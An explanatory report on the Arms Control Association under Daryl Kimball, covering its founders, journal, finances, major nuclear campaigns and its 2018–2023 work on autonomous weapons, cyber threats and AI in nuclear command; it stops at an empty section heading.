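# The Arms Control Association under Daryl Kimball, and how military AI entered its agenda

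## The association, its journal and its funders

The Arms Control Association (ACA) is a small membership organisation in Washington, D.C., that publishes a monthly journal, *Arms Control Today*, and campaigns for limits on nuclear, chemical, biological and some conventional weapons. Daryl Kimball has run it since 2001. In June 2026 it had ten staff and a yearly budget of around $1.6 million, according to the programme for its *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

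In arms control, rival states accept limits on the weapons they hold against each other. They may cap numbers, ban a type of weapon, stop testing or let in inspectors, usually by treaty. Disarmament aims to eliminate a weapon altogether, while nonproliferation aims to keep others from acquiring it. ACA works on all three. The usual argument for arms control is that it can slow or stop a dangerous arms race. New Paradigms Forum's *A Perspective upon Arms Control* is more guarded, arguing that arms races are not destabilising in themselves but can become so, especially when one side might pull ahead. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

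Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces through planning, assessing threats, making decisions and giving orders. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, networks, procedures and people through which leaders exercise that authority. For example, a president deciding whether a radar warning is real is exercising NC2, while the radar, the officers who read it and the line to the president are part of NC3. A government that fears losing its NC3 to a first strike has a reason to launch early, so a fault in NC3 can damage strategic stability.

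ACA does research and informs the public, but it cannot negotiate for the United States. That was once the job of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created in September 1961. ADST's *Stopping the Madness Through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016) lists the agency's tasks as carrying out research, preparing and managing American participation in international talks, and informing the public. Unlike a typical university institute, ACA also asks its readers to write to Congress. It reported that it lobbies in its tax return for the year to June 2024, which the website Siviq itemises. American law allows charities to lobby within limits.

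### The founders

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, started the Arms Control Association (ACA) as a project in 1971, and ACA became independent in 1972, according to the association's *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' network with little sympathy for disarmament campaigns, also traces ACA to the Endowment in 1971. The Internal Revenue Service recognised ACA as tax-exempt in 1973, according to Granted AI's *Arms Control Association*, a profile built from tax records. The exemption lets American donors deduct their gifts, on which ACA depends.

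ACA's early leaders came from ACDA. President Kennedy chose William Foster as the agency's first director. Foster helped negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which confined nuclear tests to underground sites, and the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. He became ACA's first board chair. Herbert Scoville worked at the agency from 1963 to 1969, where he developed positions on the same two treaties and took part in the first planning for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. The Scoville Fellowship's *Herbert Scoville Jr* names him as a founder of both ACA and the Endowment's Arms Control Project. He later served as ACA's president and led nongovernmental opposition to the MX, a large new American missile.

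Gerard Smith, the second board chair, may be better described as an early recruit than as a founder. ACA names him alongside its founders, but in 1971 he was still the chief American negotiator at SALT. Those talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, as the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* recounts, and did not produce an agreement until May 1972.

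Through these careers, the new group's leaders had learned what a Soviet delegation would and would not sign. They also knew the officials who had replaced them, and critics could hardly call them naive about nuclear weapons. Their experience probably shaped ACA's approach too, since men who had spent a decade on treaties were likely to favour negotiated, verifiable steps. ACA still describes its proposals as "pragmatic".

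People have continued to move back and forth between ACA and the government. Thomas Countryman, the current chair, was acting undersecretary of state for arms control and international security. Bonnie Jenkins left the board, held the same undersecretary's post from 2021 to 2024, and returned to the board in 2025. Kingston Reif directed ACA's disarmament policy work for seven years before he became a deputy assistant secretary of defense. ACDA no longer exists. In an April newsletter of the Arms Control Association (2025), Kimball blamed congressional Republicans, who forced the White House in 1997 to shrink the agency and fold it into the State Department.

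### *Arms Control Today*

ACA gives two starting dates for its journal. Its chronology dates the name *Arms Control Today* to 1974, while Arms Control Today's *2024 Media Kit* (2024) counts publication from 1972. ACA probably put out a newsletter from 1972 and renamed it two years later. The newsletter became a journal in 1985, and the next year the physicist Hans Bethe called it "by far the best magazine in the field", which ACA still quotes. The contents went online in 1997. The journal now appears ten times a year, with double issues in winter and summer.

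An issue of Arms Control Today contains news reports, an editorial under the standing title "Focus", and longer signed articles called features. *Volume 55, Number 9* (2025) carried news reports on President Trump's announcement that the United States would resume nuclear testing, on stalled talks with Iran, on new missiles in both Koreas and on a United Nations discussion of AI. Kimball wrote that issue's editorial. In an undated appeal to donors, the Arms Control Association counted 67 features and 272 news reports over 20 issues, or about three features and fourteen news reports an issue.

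The editors of Arms Control Today commission many of its features and also accept unsolicited drafts. The journal's *Submissions and Letters* sets the usual length at 2,500 words, with endnotes, and calls for analysis of a current policy problem and a proposed remedy. Purely academic discussions and plain reporting do not qualify. The list of welcome topics now includes "AI as it pertains to WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). The journal also publishes book reviews, historical essays, and a series for writers aged 35 or younger who have not appeared in it before. An editorial team meets monthly to choose among submissions, then edits those it selects in several stages. The guidelines do not mention outside referees, so a feature's authority rests on its author and endnotes, not on peer review.

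ACA describes the journal's readers as American and foreign officials, diplomats, scientists, teachers, students, military personnel, contractors and journalists. It sends free digital copies to every congressional office, to key committees and to missions at the United Nations, but its advertising material includes no figures on how many of these recipients open them.

Each issue carries a notice that the opinions in it belong solely to their authors and should not be attributed to ACA, its board, its staff or its supporters. The January/February 2026 issue of Arms Control Today (2026) has the standard wording. The notice allows serving diplomats, retired generals and disarmament campaigners to write for the journal without agreeing with its publisher, and foundations to fund it without answering for every article. The notice's wording covers even Kimball's editorials, but in practice they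 are a good guide to what ACA is campaigning for, unlike features by outside scholars.

### Where the money comes from

In the financial year ending June 2024, ACA took in $1,588,444 and spent $1,816,177, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*. The shortfall of $227,733 was about an eighth of spending.

The itemised return at Siviq lists $198,971 in membership dues, $1,355,695 in other gifts and grants (about 85% of income), $27,274 in event fees and $6,504 in miscellaneous income. The association spent $1,151,460 on pay, or 63% of its spending, including $124,630 for Kimball. *Arms Control Today* cost $419,435 to produce, more than twice what membership dues brought in.

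ACA's net assets still rose that year, from $1,276,408 to $1,550,281. A $385,385 correction relating to earlier years and $116,222 in paper gains on investments together outweighed the deficit.

A later filing shows a second large shortfall. ProPublica's figures for the last five years run as follows.

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses | Balance | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,672,403 | $1,456,985 | +$215,418 | $1,531,353 |
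| 2022 | $1,516,827 | $1,536,234 | −$19,407 | $1,475,254 |
| 2023 | $1,645,116 | $1,664,093 | −$18,977 | $1,276,408 |
| 2024 | $1,588,444 | $1,816,177 | −$227,733 | $1,550,281 |
| 2025 | $1,490,547 | $1,689,329 | −$198,782 | $1,317,256 |

A single deficit is weak evidence of financial trouble, because a charity can record a grant of several years as revenue in the year the funder promises it, then show losses while it spends the money. ACA's revenue has also swung before, from $1,959,593 in 2012 to $805,426 in 2015. Still, four deficits in a row suggest a trend, and ACA's net assets in June 2025 equaled about nine months of spending.

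For most of ACA's life, its most important funder on record was the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation of Chicago. The MacArthur Foundation's *Arms Control Association* lists 21 grants between 1984 and 2022, worth $7,052,000 in total. The first was $150,000 in 1984, and the largest was $1.2 million over three years in 2018. One grant of $500,000 came with an award for "creative and effective" institutions and went towards a financial reserve and plans for fundraising and communications. ACA has ever since quoted the praise that accompanied the award, for an impact "disproportionate to its small size", though this is not an independent assessment because it came from ACA's own funder.

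In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the nuclear field. That July, Kimball gave the reasons in the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. In 2015 MacArthur had adopted the goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025, but its board now saw no "line of sight" to that goal. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* gives much the same explanation, along with a closing date of December 2023 and a figure of $30 million for final grants to the field. MacArthur awarded ACA its last grant, $650,000 over two years, in 2022.

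Kimball found it puzzling that the board had not just changed the goal. He has a point about ACA's own grants. MacArthur's awards of 2014 and 2016 dealt partly with nuclear material, but the three largest awards after that, in 2018, 2021 and 2022, paid for ACA's general operations across many nuclear topics. Failure to eliminate the world's plutonium stocks is a very poor measure of whether that money was well spent. Krepon complained more broadly in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that problems of this size are hard to eradicate, and that a year in which nothing terrible happens is already a success for a grantmaker. That may be true, but it is very hard to check, and a board that wanted measurable results understandably grew impatient.

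With MacArthur gone, ACA relies on the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which Kimball in 2025 called the largest private philanthropy in nuclear weapons policy. The corporation is a grantmaking foundation, separate from the Carnegie Endowment that gave ACA its start. In June 2026 the corporation renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, as Ford (2026) announced in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name*. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Arms Control Association* lists eleven grants to ACA from 2009 to 2025, most of them for two years.

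The stated purposes of these grants changed. In 2017, 2019 and 2021 Carnegie paid for work on treaties, missile defence, nuclear testing and modernisation, with an emphasis on bipartisan agreement in Washington. The general grant of June 2023 added work on new risks from emerging technologies, and the renewal of June 2025 kept that wording. A separate grant in September 2025 pays for a project on AI in nuclear operations.

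Carnegie's total is harder to establish. InfluenceWatch's *Arms Control Association*, a critical profile that labels ACA "left-of-center", puts Carnegie's grants at $4,625,000 for 2009 to 2023. Its MacArthur total matches MacArthur's own, which gives the Carnegie figure some credibility, but it still comes from a critic. Granted AI's list shows single Carnegie payments for general support of about $313,000 in 2021 and $391,000 in 2023. Payments of that size would put Carnegie in the same range as MacArthur at its most generous.

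The other funders give much less. Granted AI records grants of $75,000 from the Prospect Hill Foundation and $45,000 from the New-Land Foundation in 2022, and $40,000 from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 2024 for work on nuclear risks in the Middle East. ACA's 2026 list of institutional donors also includes Ploughshares, whose grants later drew political criticism, and the Samuel Rubin Foundation, which supported ACA's research on military technology.

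ACA states that it accepts no US government funding "of any kind". Its 2024 return is consistent with this, since dues and other private gifts account for all the contributions it reports. ACA does accept money from other governments. Its 2026 donor list includes the German Federal Foreign Office and a weapons-threat programme of Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry.

### What dependence means for a staff of ten

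When MacArthur announced its exit, it was giving ACA $400,000 a year, a quarter of a $1.6 million budget that supported 11.5 full-time posts. That sum covers four or five salaries at ACA's average pay in 2024, roughly $89,000 per employee. Membership dues could not easily replace it, because they start at $25 and ACA would need 16,000 new members at that rate. In the summer of 2025 Kimball (2025) appealed to supporters for $50,000, an eighth of what MacArthur had given each year.

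ACA also has few other foundations to turn to, and its peers are seeking money from the same ones. In *'A big blow'*, John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, told his supporters that MacArthur's exit would cost the Center $335,000 a year out of about $1.2 million (Tierney 2021). An opinion article in The Hill names Ford, Hewlett and several other foundations that had left the field earlier. Hewlett had given ACA $200,000 in 2012. In April 2025, Kimball welcomed the news that Carnegie was launching a consortium of funders with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, but that money is for the whole field and amounts to about a third of MacArthur's final grants.

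ACA's budget in 2026 is about the same as in 2021, and it has one or two fewer staff. Its dependence on funders matters more for what the staff work on than for the association's size. General support lets Kimball decide what an analyst works on, whereas a project grant fixes the subject in advance. The 2025 AI project is funded by a project grant, which ACA applied for after Carnegie invited proposals on emerging technologies and nuclear risk. ACA had been interested in the subject well before then, and had launched a project on regulating new military technologies in 2021, but in an office of ten, a two-year grant can turn an interest into a programme.

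## Daryl Kimball's leadership in four Washington campaigns

Daryl Kimball grew up in Oxford, Ohio, where his father taught the history of American foreign policy. His mother went from county to county organising for the Nuclear Freeze, the mass movement of the early 1980s to halt the arms race. Kimball began a doctorate in comparative politics, grew disillusioned, and moved to Washington in August 1989, as he recalls in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Daryl Kimball* (2023). He came on a Scoville Peace Fellowship, a programme named after an early ACA president that places young people in arms control groups. He later told the Scoville Fellowship that he would probably not have been in Washington without it.

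The fellowship took him to Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), a disarmament group, where he stayed until 1997. He first researched the damage that weapons production and testing did to health and the environment, then ran press and lobbying campaigns against testing. In 1991 a protest movement in Kazakhstan forced the closure of the Soviet test site there, and Mikhail Gorbachev declared a temporary halt to Soviet tests. Members of Congress responded that October with a bill to suspend American tests. PSR lobbied hard for it, and in 1992 Congress passed it over the objections of President George H. W. Bush. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since. According to the Arms Control Association's *Daryl G. Kimball, Executive Director*, Kimball "spearheaded" the nongovernmental side of that effort and of the campaign a year later urging President Clinton to extend the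 moratorium.

The moratorium led to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. From 1997 Kimball ran the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of 17 organisations whose main aim was to get the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Kimball says that the Clinton administration had not prepared a public campaign, and that his coalition had warned both the White House and senators that the treaty lacked the votes to pass. Someone on the Democratic side, who Kimball thinks was Joe Biden, nevertheless agreed to a short debate and a vote.

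Kimball took over ACA at the end of August 2001 and completed 25 years in the post in August 2026. ACA's chair marked the anniversary in *Honoring 25 Years on the Arms Control Front Lines* (Countryman, 2026). Within about a month of his start, the attacks of 11 September had turned the security debate towards terrorism, and the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which supplied a third of ACA's budget, had decided to dissolve. Some people advised Kimball to rename the group the Non-Proliferation Association, since the new Bush administration had no interest in arms control, but he refused.

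### What Kimball thinks advocacy can do

Kimball told the Wilson Center interviewer that outcomes have many causes, that elections fought over other issues often settle nuclear policy, and that national leaders bear most of the responsibility for what happens. But he thinks some decisions come down to one moment, when a push of "three to four degrees" in the right direction can change the result entirely. No group can push hard enough alone. He attributes the successes of the 1980s and 1990s to groups agreeing on a few goals, and part of the later weakness to groups scattering across Iraq, terrorism and other causes.

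Kimball is wary of claiming credit, because every victory has "1000 fathers and mothers". He would judge the movement by whether nuclear weapons matter less, whether there are fewer of them, whether they have spread, and whether they are less likely to be used. These are sensible tests for a whole movement but not much help in judging ACA, since arsenals can shrink for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

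In its own campaigns, ACA tends to publish a technical article, brief reporters and congressional staff on it, and build a coalition with groups that have the members or credentials it lacks. Where it can, it also gives a legislator a text to introduce. In 2007 ACA drafted a plan for strengthening the nonproliferation system, which Senators Barack Obama and Chuck Hagel introduced as a bill that August. ACA calls the bill the blueprint for the nuclear strategy Obama set out in Prague in 2009, and quotes a letter in which he thanked the group for its "substantial contribution" to the legislation. Because it comes from a sponsor of the bill, the letter is better evidence of ACA's influence than most of what the group offers. It supports ACA's claim to have contributed to the bill, but doesn't show that the bill was the blueprint for the Prague strategy.

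### The nuclear earth penetrator, 2003–2005

An earth penetrator is a bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes, so that more of its energy reaches a buried target. The United States already had a nuclear one, but it could not survive impact with some kinds of terrain. After a policy review in 2001, the Bush administration proposed studying a tougher version, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator.

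Supporters wanted to be able to threaten underground nuclear sites that North Korea or Iran might build, according to Government Executive's *Pros and cons of new nuclear weapons debated* (2003). Linton Brooks, who ran the government's nuclear weapons agency, told Congress that it would be unwise to leave adversaries any refuge beyond American reach. Supporters could answer the charge that such a weapon would make nuclear war more likely by saying that it might deter the acts that would lead a president to use it. Medalia (2005), in *Bunker Busters*, gives both that reply and the opposing view, that if deterrence failed the weapon would widen the circumstances in which a president might use nuclear weapons.

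ACA's contribution began in early 2003, when *Arms Control Today* published an article by two scientists, a former diplomat, and a former vice president of Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories (Drell, Goodby and colleagues, in *A Strategic Choice*). They wrote that a warhead dropped from the air can go at most about 50 feet into dry rock before it breaks up. To destroy a hardened bunker 1,000 feet down, it would therefore need a yield well above 100 kilotons, at least seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A small weapon could not reach such a bunker, yet even a one-kiloton explosion at a depth of 20 to 50 feet would throw out more than a million cubic feet of radioactive debris. They also thought that new American nuclear weapons would weaken the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most countries agree not to have any.

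On 29 April 2003 ACA held a press briefing, recorded in its *New Nuclear Weapons vs. Nonproliferation* (2003). The speakers included Sidney Drell, the article's lead author, and Senator Edward Kennedy, whose committee was about to consider the administration's request. Reporters could pick up copies of the article and of an ACA briefing paper dated the day before (Kucia and Kimball (2003), in *New Nuclear Policies, New Weapons, New Dangers*). Journalists from the *Guardian*, *Congressional Quarterly* and National Public Radio asked questions.

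The weapon's opponents then lost most of the floor votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* traces the fight through two budgets. In 2004 the House voted 214 to 204 against an amendment to move the money elsewhere, and the Senate voted 55 to 42 against an amendment to bar the funding. Both amendments were to authorisation bills, which permit spending, but appropriations bills provide the money. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican, chaired the House appropriations subcommittee responsible for the weapon's funding, which cut the entire $27.6 million request. Senator Pete Domenici, his counterpart and a backer of the weapon, accepted the cut in a year-end deal that brought more money to the weapons laboratories in his state, New Mexico.

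The administration had also damaged its own case with a 2005 budget that showed $484.7 million over five years for a project Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had insisted was only a study. Brooks explained that the law required a five-year projection and that the figures for later years were placeholders, but this did little to reassure senators of either party.

Rumsfeld asked for the money again the next year, and Hobson blocked it again. On 25 October 2005 Domenici announced that the weapons agency had dropped its request and would turn to conventional penetrators. Boese pointed out in *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker Buster Again* that the agency had said only that it supported renaming the programme. The discrepancy made no difference, because the agency requested no money the following year and closed the project.

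The Arms Control Association says that the 2003 article "sparked" the campaign in Congress, and that the *Washington Post* credited it in 2005 with leading the opposition. "Sparked" is too strong, since Congress had already ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study the weapon's effects before the article appeared. That study, published in April 2005, supported Drell and his co-authors on fallout. But it also found that nuclear penetrators could threaten many important bunkers that conventional ones could not, which was the administration's central point.

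Other accounts divide the credit for stopping the nuclear bunker-buster differently. History News Network's *Why Bush Abandoned the Plan for New Nukes* names four lobbying groups but not ACA. Kimball (2005), in *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker-Buster*, gave much of the credit to Hobson.

Hobson explained his position at ACA's annual luncheon in February 2005. In the extracts in AIP's *Rep. David Hobson on Administration's Nuclear Weapons Initiatives* (2005), his main complaint was that nobody had shown him a military requirement for the weapon, even after a full day of briefings at Strategic Command. As a budget chairman, he hardly needed ACA to think of that objection. The Arms Control Association's *2005 Annual Meeting & Luncheon* (2005) also quotes a line he had written, that it was hypocritical to start new weapons while asking Iran and North Korea to give theirs up, which is close to the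 argument in the journal. ACA probably gave the opposition better arguments and a respectable platform, but it was Hobson who had the power to remove the money.

### India's exemption from nuclear trade rules, 2005–2008

ACA's next campaign, against a nuclear trade exception for India, began while Hobson was still fighting his, and ACA lost. India has never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. Under the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, India could not buy reactors or fuel unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek an exception to this requirement. They needed a change in American law and the consent of every member of the Suppliers Group.

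Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, argued that the deal would bring India into the nonproliferation mainstream after decades outside it. India would put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, burn less coal and become a closer partner of the United States. Support from Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, made it hard to dismiss the deal as a commercial favour. Critics answered that the other eight reactors could keep serving the weapons programme, and that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. They also worried about what other countries would conclude if a state outside the treaty got the benefits of membership.

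The Arms Control Association (ACA) led a coalition of American and foreign groups and experts against the exemption. The coalition lost at each stage. Congress passed an enabling law in 2006, the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the waiver in September 2008, and Congress approved the final agreement weeks later. ACA says the campaign "almost tipped the balance" and led Congress and the administration to add key restrictions.

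The first claim is hard to reconcile with the final votes in Congress, which were 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It is more plausible for the Suppliers Group, where any one member could block the waiver and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last days.

The 2006 law limited sales of technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and the exemption would end if India conducted another nuclear test. But members of Congress and the governments that held out had their own doubts about the deal. ACA's history cites no legislator or diplomat who adopted a condition because of the campaign, so its influence on the restrictions is plausible but unconfirmed.

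### The Iran nuclear deal, 2013–2018

Iran was enriching uranium and building a reactor at Arak that could produce plutonium. Either material can fuel a bomb. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit both activities and allow inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions.

ACA had been writing about Iran's Arak reactor since 2006. During the negotiations, *Arms Control Today* published an article on how to resolve the dispute over the reactor, and ACA wrote a paper with the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, on how much enrichment capacity Iran might keep. Kelsey Davenport, ACA's nonproliferation director, followed the talks in Vienna, Geneva, Lausanne and New York and reported on them in a newsletter. ACA says that this work "shaped the thinking" on the negotiations. The final agreement required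 Iran to redesign the reactor to produce far less plutonium. This is consistent with ACA's claim, but the negotiators had their own engineers, and the idea may have come from several sources.

The deal's opponents had serious objections. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told Congress in March 2015 that the agreement would pave Iran's way to a bomb, because it left much of the country's nuclear infrastructure in place and its main limits would expire in about a decade. President Trump made similar complaints when he withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and added that it did nothing about Iran's missiles. Supporters replied that the alternative was either no limits on Iran's nuclear program or a war.

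In the 2015 fight in Congress over the Iran nuclear deal, ACA collected statements from experts who supported it and supplied information to congressional staff. ACA was part of a much larger effort whose hub was Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that funds work against nuclear weapons, as its former president explains in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Joseph Cirincione* (2023). Ploughshares paid for joint projects that brought experts into agreement, helped advocacy groups take the results to politicians, and worked on messages for the public. Cirincione compared the network to linked telescopes that together can see what none could alone. The deal survived the congressional vote that September.

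This arrangement became a scandal in May 2016. In a *New York Times Magazine* profile, Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Obama, spoke of an "echo chamber" of outside voices. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, quoted his remark that these groups had said "things that validated what we had given them to say". An Associated Press story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser then reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 the year before to help cover the deal and related subjects. Critics concluded that the apparent agreement among experts and journalists had been bought.

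The Ploughshares Fund replied that the profile gave "a grossly skewed version of reality" and that there was nothing underhand in paying security experts (Ploughshares Fund's *Setting the Record Straight*). In a separate reply to a Bloomberg columnist, it said it was proud to have led the Iran strategy group but had funded only about an eighth of the group's members over five years. It added that opponents of the deal had vastly outspent supporters. NPR said that an editorial firewall kept funders away from its coverage. Nonprofit Quarterly thought the public statements of Ploughshares and the White House made this harder to show.

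The criticism applies to ACA because Cirincione says the core of Ploughshares' money always went to established arms control groups. InfluenceWatch lists a $215,000 grant to ACA in 2019. Grants are unlikely to have determined ACA's position, since it had wanted negotiated limits on dangerous nuclear programmes for decades. The better complaint is that a long list of signatures on an expert statement is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks when one foundation pays for projects designed to produce consensus. A congressional office reading the list had no easy way to allow for that.

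After Trump's withdrawal, ACA lobbied for both governments to return to compliance, but they never did. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United Nations restored its sanctions in September. In its October newsletter, the Arms Control Association (2025) called the agreement "successful but now defunct".

### New START, 2010–2026

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other. In 2008, ACA had published Rose Gottemoeller's ideas for such an agreement. She was a member of its board, and the next year she became the chief American negotiator.

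The Senate had to approve New START by a two-thirds majority, so the administration needed Republican votes. Mitt Romney, who was preparing to run for president, argued that the treaty would hamper American missile defences and that it ignored Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons. Other Republicans wanted guaranteed funding to rebuild the American arsenal. ACA campaigned for the treaty alongside the other groups that Ploughshares was coordinating, and the Senate approved it in December 2010.

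Cirincione told the Wilson Center that Obama had to commit to the rebuilding programme to secure New START, and expected a follow-on agreement to make much of the programme unnecessary. That agreement never came, and some of New START's supporters spent the next decade trying to undo the commitment. From 2011 ACA campaigned against the cost of the programme, which Kimball now puts at about a trillion dollars over ten years.

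The MacArthur award came in January 2011, a few weeks after the Senate vote. Countryman cites the award in describing ACA as influential under administrations that would listen, but the award's praise is too general to show that ACA influenced any particular vote.

New START ran for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration held out for a broader agreement that would cover more Russian warheads and include China. China refused to attend the talks, and American officials set out Chinese flags at the empty seats, which Kimball regards as a publicity stunt. ACA gathered support for a simple extension from military figures and members of both parties, and Countryman testified for it in Congress. In February 2021 President Biden and President Putin extended the treaty to February 2026. According to the newsletter, ACA "successfully lobbied" Biden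 for the extension. Biden had promised it as a candidate, so the lobbying can have done little more than hold him to that promise.

As the last deadline approached, ACA proposed that both countries keep observing the limits informally while they negotiated. Kimball says ACA had suggested this as early as 2022. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one year, and Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. ACA asked supporters to write to Congress and, with Austria's mission to the United Nations, briefed more than 50 delegates in New York. Austria then issued a statement, backed by 33 states, on the value of American-Russian arms control. Washington gave no formal answer to Putin's offer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

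The administration answered the next day. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a deal with Russia alone no longer addressed the nuclear dangers the United States faces. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly, and some strategists want to add between 400 and 1,000 deployed American warheads to deter Russia and China at once. A congressional commission had already proposed putting more warheads on existing missiles and buying more bombers and submarines. Critics of New START could also point out that Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and that the treaty never covered short-range weapons.

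In March, Kimball told a researcher at the PIR Center, a Russian institute, that he attributed Washington's silence to a small and disorganised circle of advisers, Trump's dislike of anything Obama had negotiated, and worry about China (Zubenko, 2026, in *A New Strategic Reality*). He called this explanation "informed speculation". He saw no military need for more warheads. The United States has almost 1,700 deployed, about as many as Russia, while China has about 600 in all and can reach American territory with only the low hundreds. He argued that in an all-out war, extra warheads would hit silos the enemy had already emptied.

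The China argument is a good reason to want something better than New START, but a weaker reason to refuse a one-year pause, since the United States would have been free to build up afterwards. Without inspections, though, each side would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other. Kimball proposes that Washington negotiate with Moscow on all types of nuclear weapon and on missile defence, and hold separate talks with Beijing. China has rejected three-way negotiations but did meet American officials once, in November 2023. Britain and France could meanwhile freeze their numbers of missiles and submarines, which outsiders can count more easily than warheads. When Kimball spoke, the administration had still made no formal proposal to China.

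## The articles and reports of 2018–2023 on AI, autonomy and cyber

Between 2018 and 2023, ACA tried to work out what arms control could do about weapons whose behavior depends on software, first in six articles by Michael Klare and then in two reports. Inspectors could count the items that New START limited, but there is very little to count in software. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their code requires a human's permission to fire.

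### Cyber and "killer robots" in the journal before 2018

*Arms Control Today* had covered parts of the subject before Klare. It reported on the Obama administration's cyber strategies in June and August 2011, according to the archive listing in the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology*. By the end of 2013 it had also covered autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, agreed to hold a first informal meeting on these weapons. The magazine's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) quoted a Human Rights Watch campaigner who was struck by how little opposition there had been.

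In October 2016 the journal ran a full feature in favour of a ban, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016). It distinguished autonomous weapons from older automatic ones such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself. The Phalanx repeats programmed actions in a narrow setting, whereas an autonomous weapon would operate in the open for long periods and choose among many kinds of target. Armed forces want such weapons because they need no radio link that an enemy could jam or trace, and lose no time waiting for orders. Some supporters also hope that machines would hold their fire longer than soldiers do, because they feel no fear.

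Sauer doubted that programmers could write the laws of war into code, and pointed out that nobody can court-martial a machine. He also argued that small, hard-to-detect drones could threaten nuclear forces and that two sides' algorithms could react to each other in unforeseen ways, concerns that ACA later put at the centre of its work. He wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them, but acknowledged that verification was the main difficulty. Full autonomy may come down to a software switch, so an inspector cannot easily tell whether a weapon has it.

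The CCW moved to formal expert talks in December 2016, as Abramson reported in *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* (2017). In 2018 the journal printed Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over these weapons. Docherty's *Banning 'Killer Robots'* (2018) described this requirement as effectively a ban on weapons that lack such control.

The Arms Control Association (ACA) called for prompt negotiations on a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control in *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a statement probably from 2018. Human Rights Watch and its allies were on the same side, but argued mainly from the danger to civilians. ACA shared that concern and added that machines might hunt down an adversary's nuclear forces and so set off a nuclear war.

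### Klare's six articles

Kimball conceived a series for the journal called "Arms Control Tomorrow", and Klare wrote it. Until 2018, Klare held a professorship in peace and security studies shared by five Massachusetts institutions. In February 2023, ACA published updated versions of all six articles as chapters of one report, Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023).

| Issue | Subject | Main concern |
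|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Emerging technologies in general | Armed forces adopt them before anyone understands the risks |
| March 2019 | Autonomous weapons and the laws of war | Machines may not tell civilians from fighters |
| June 2019 | Hypersonic missiles | Defenders have minutes to judge what is coming |
| November 2019 | Cyberattack | An attack on command links may look like a nuclear first strike |
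| April 2020 | Automated nuclear command | Leaders may defer to faulty machine advice |
| December 2020 | A strategy for limits | Weapons programmes are outrunning diplomacy |

In September 2019, between the third and fourth articles, Klare attended a conference at Georgetown University where Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke on the military benefits of AI. Klare asked whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control. Shanahan replied that nobody supported AI across the Defense Department more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". He said the technology was immature and he wanted a lot of time to test it.

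Shanahan also rejected the suggestion that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose among responses fixed in advance, and direct the nuclear forces itself, saying "No. We do not." Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin had proposed this that year on the website War on the Rocks, arguing that attacks were becoming too fast for American leaders to answer in time.

Klare opens the report with his question and Shanahan's reply, and the exchange is good evidence that the worry extended well beyond disarmament campaigners. But the technology's immaturity is only a reason to wait, and enough testing could remove it. Shanahan, who later wrote for the journal himself, gave a more lasting reason when he called the use of nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision", since better software would not weaken that objection.

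### How a cyberattack could lead to a nuclear launch

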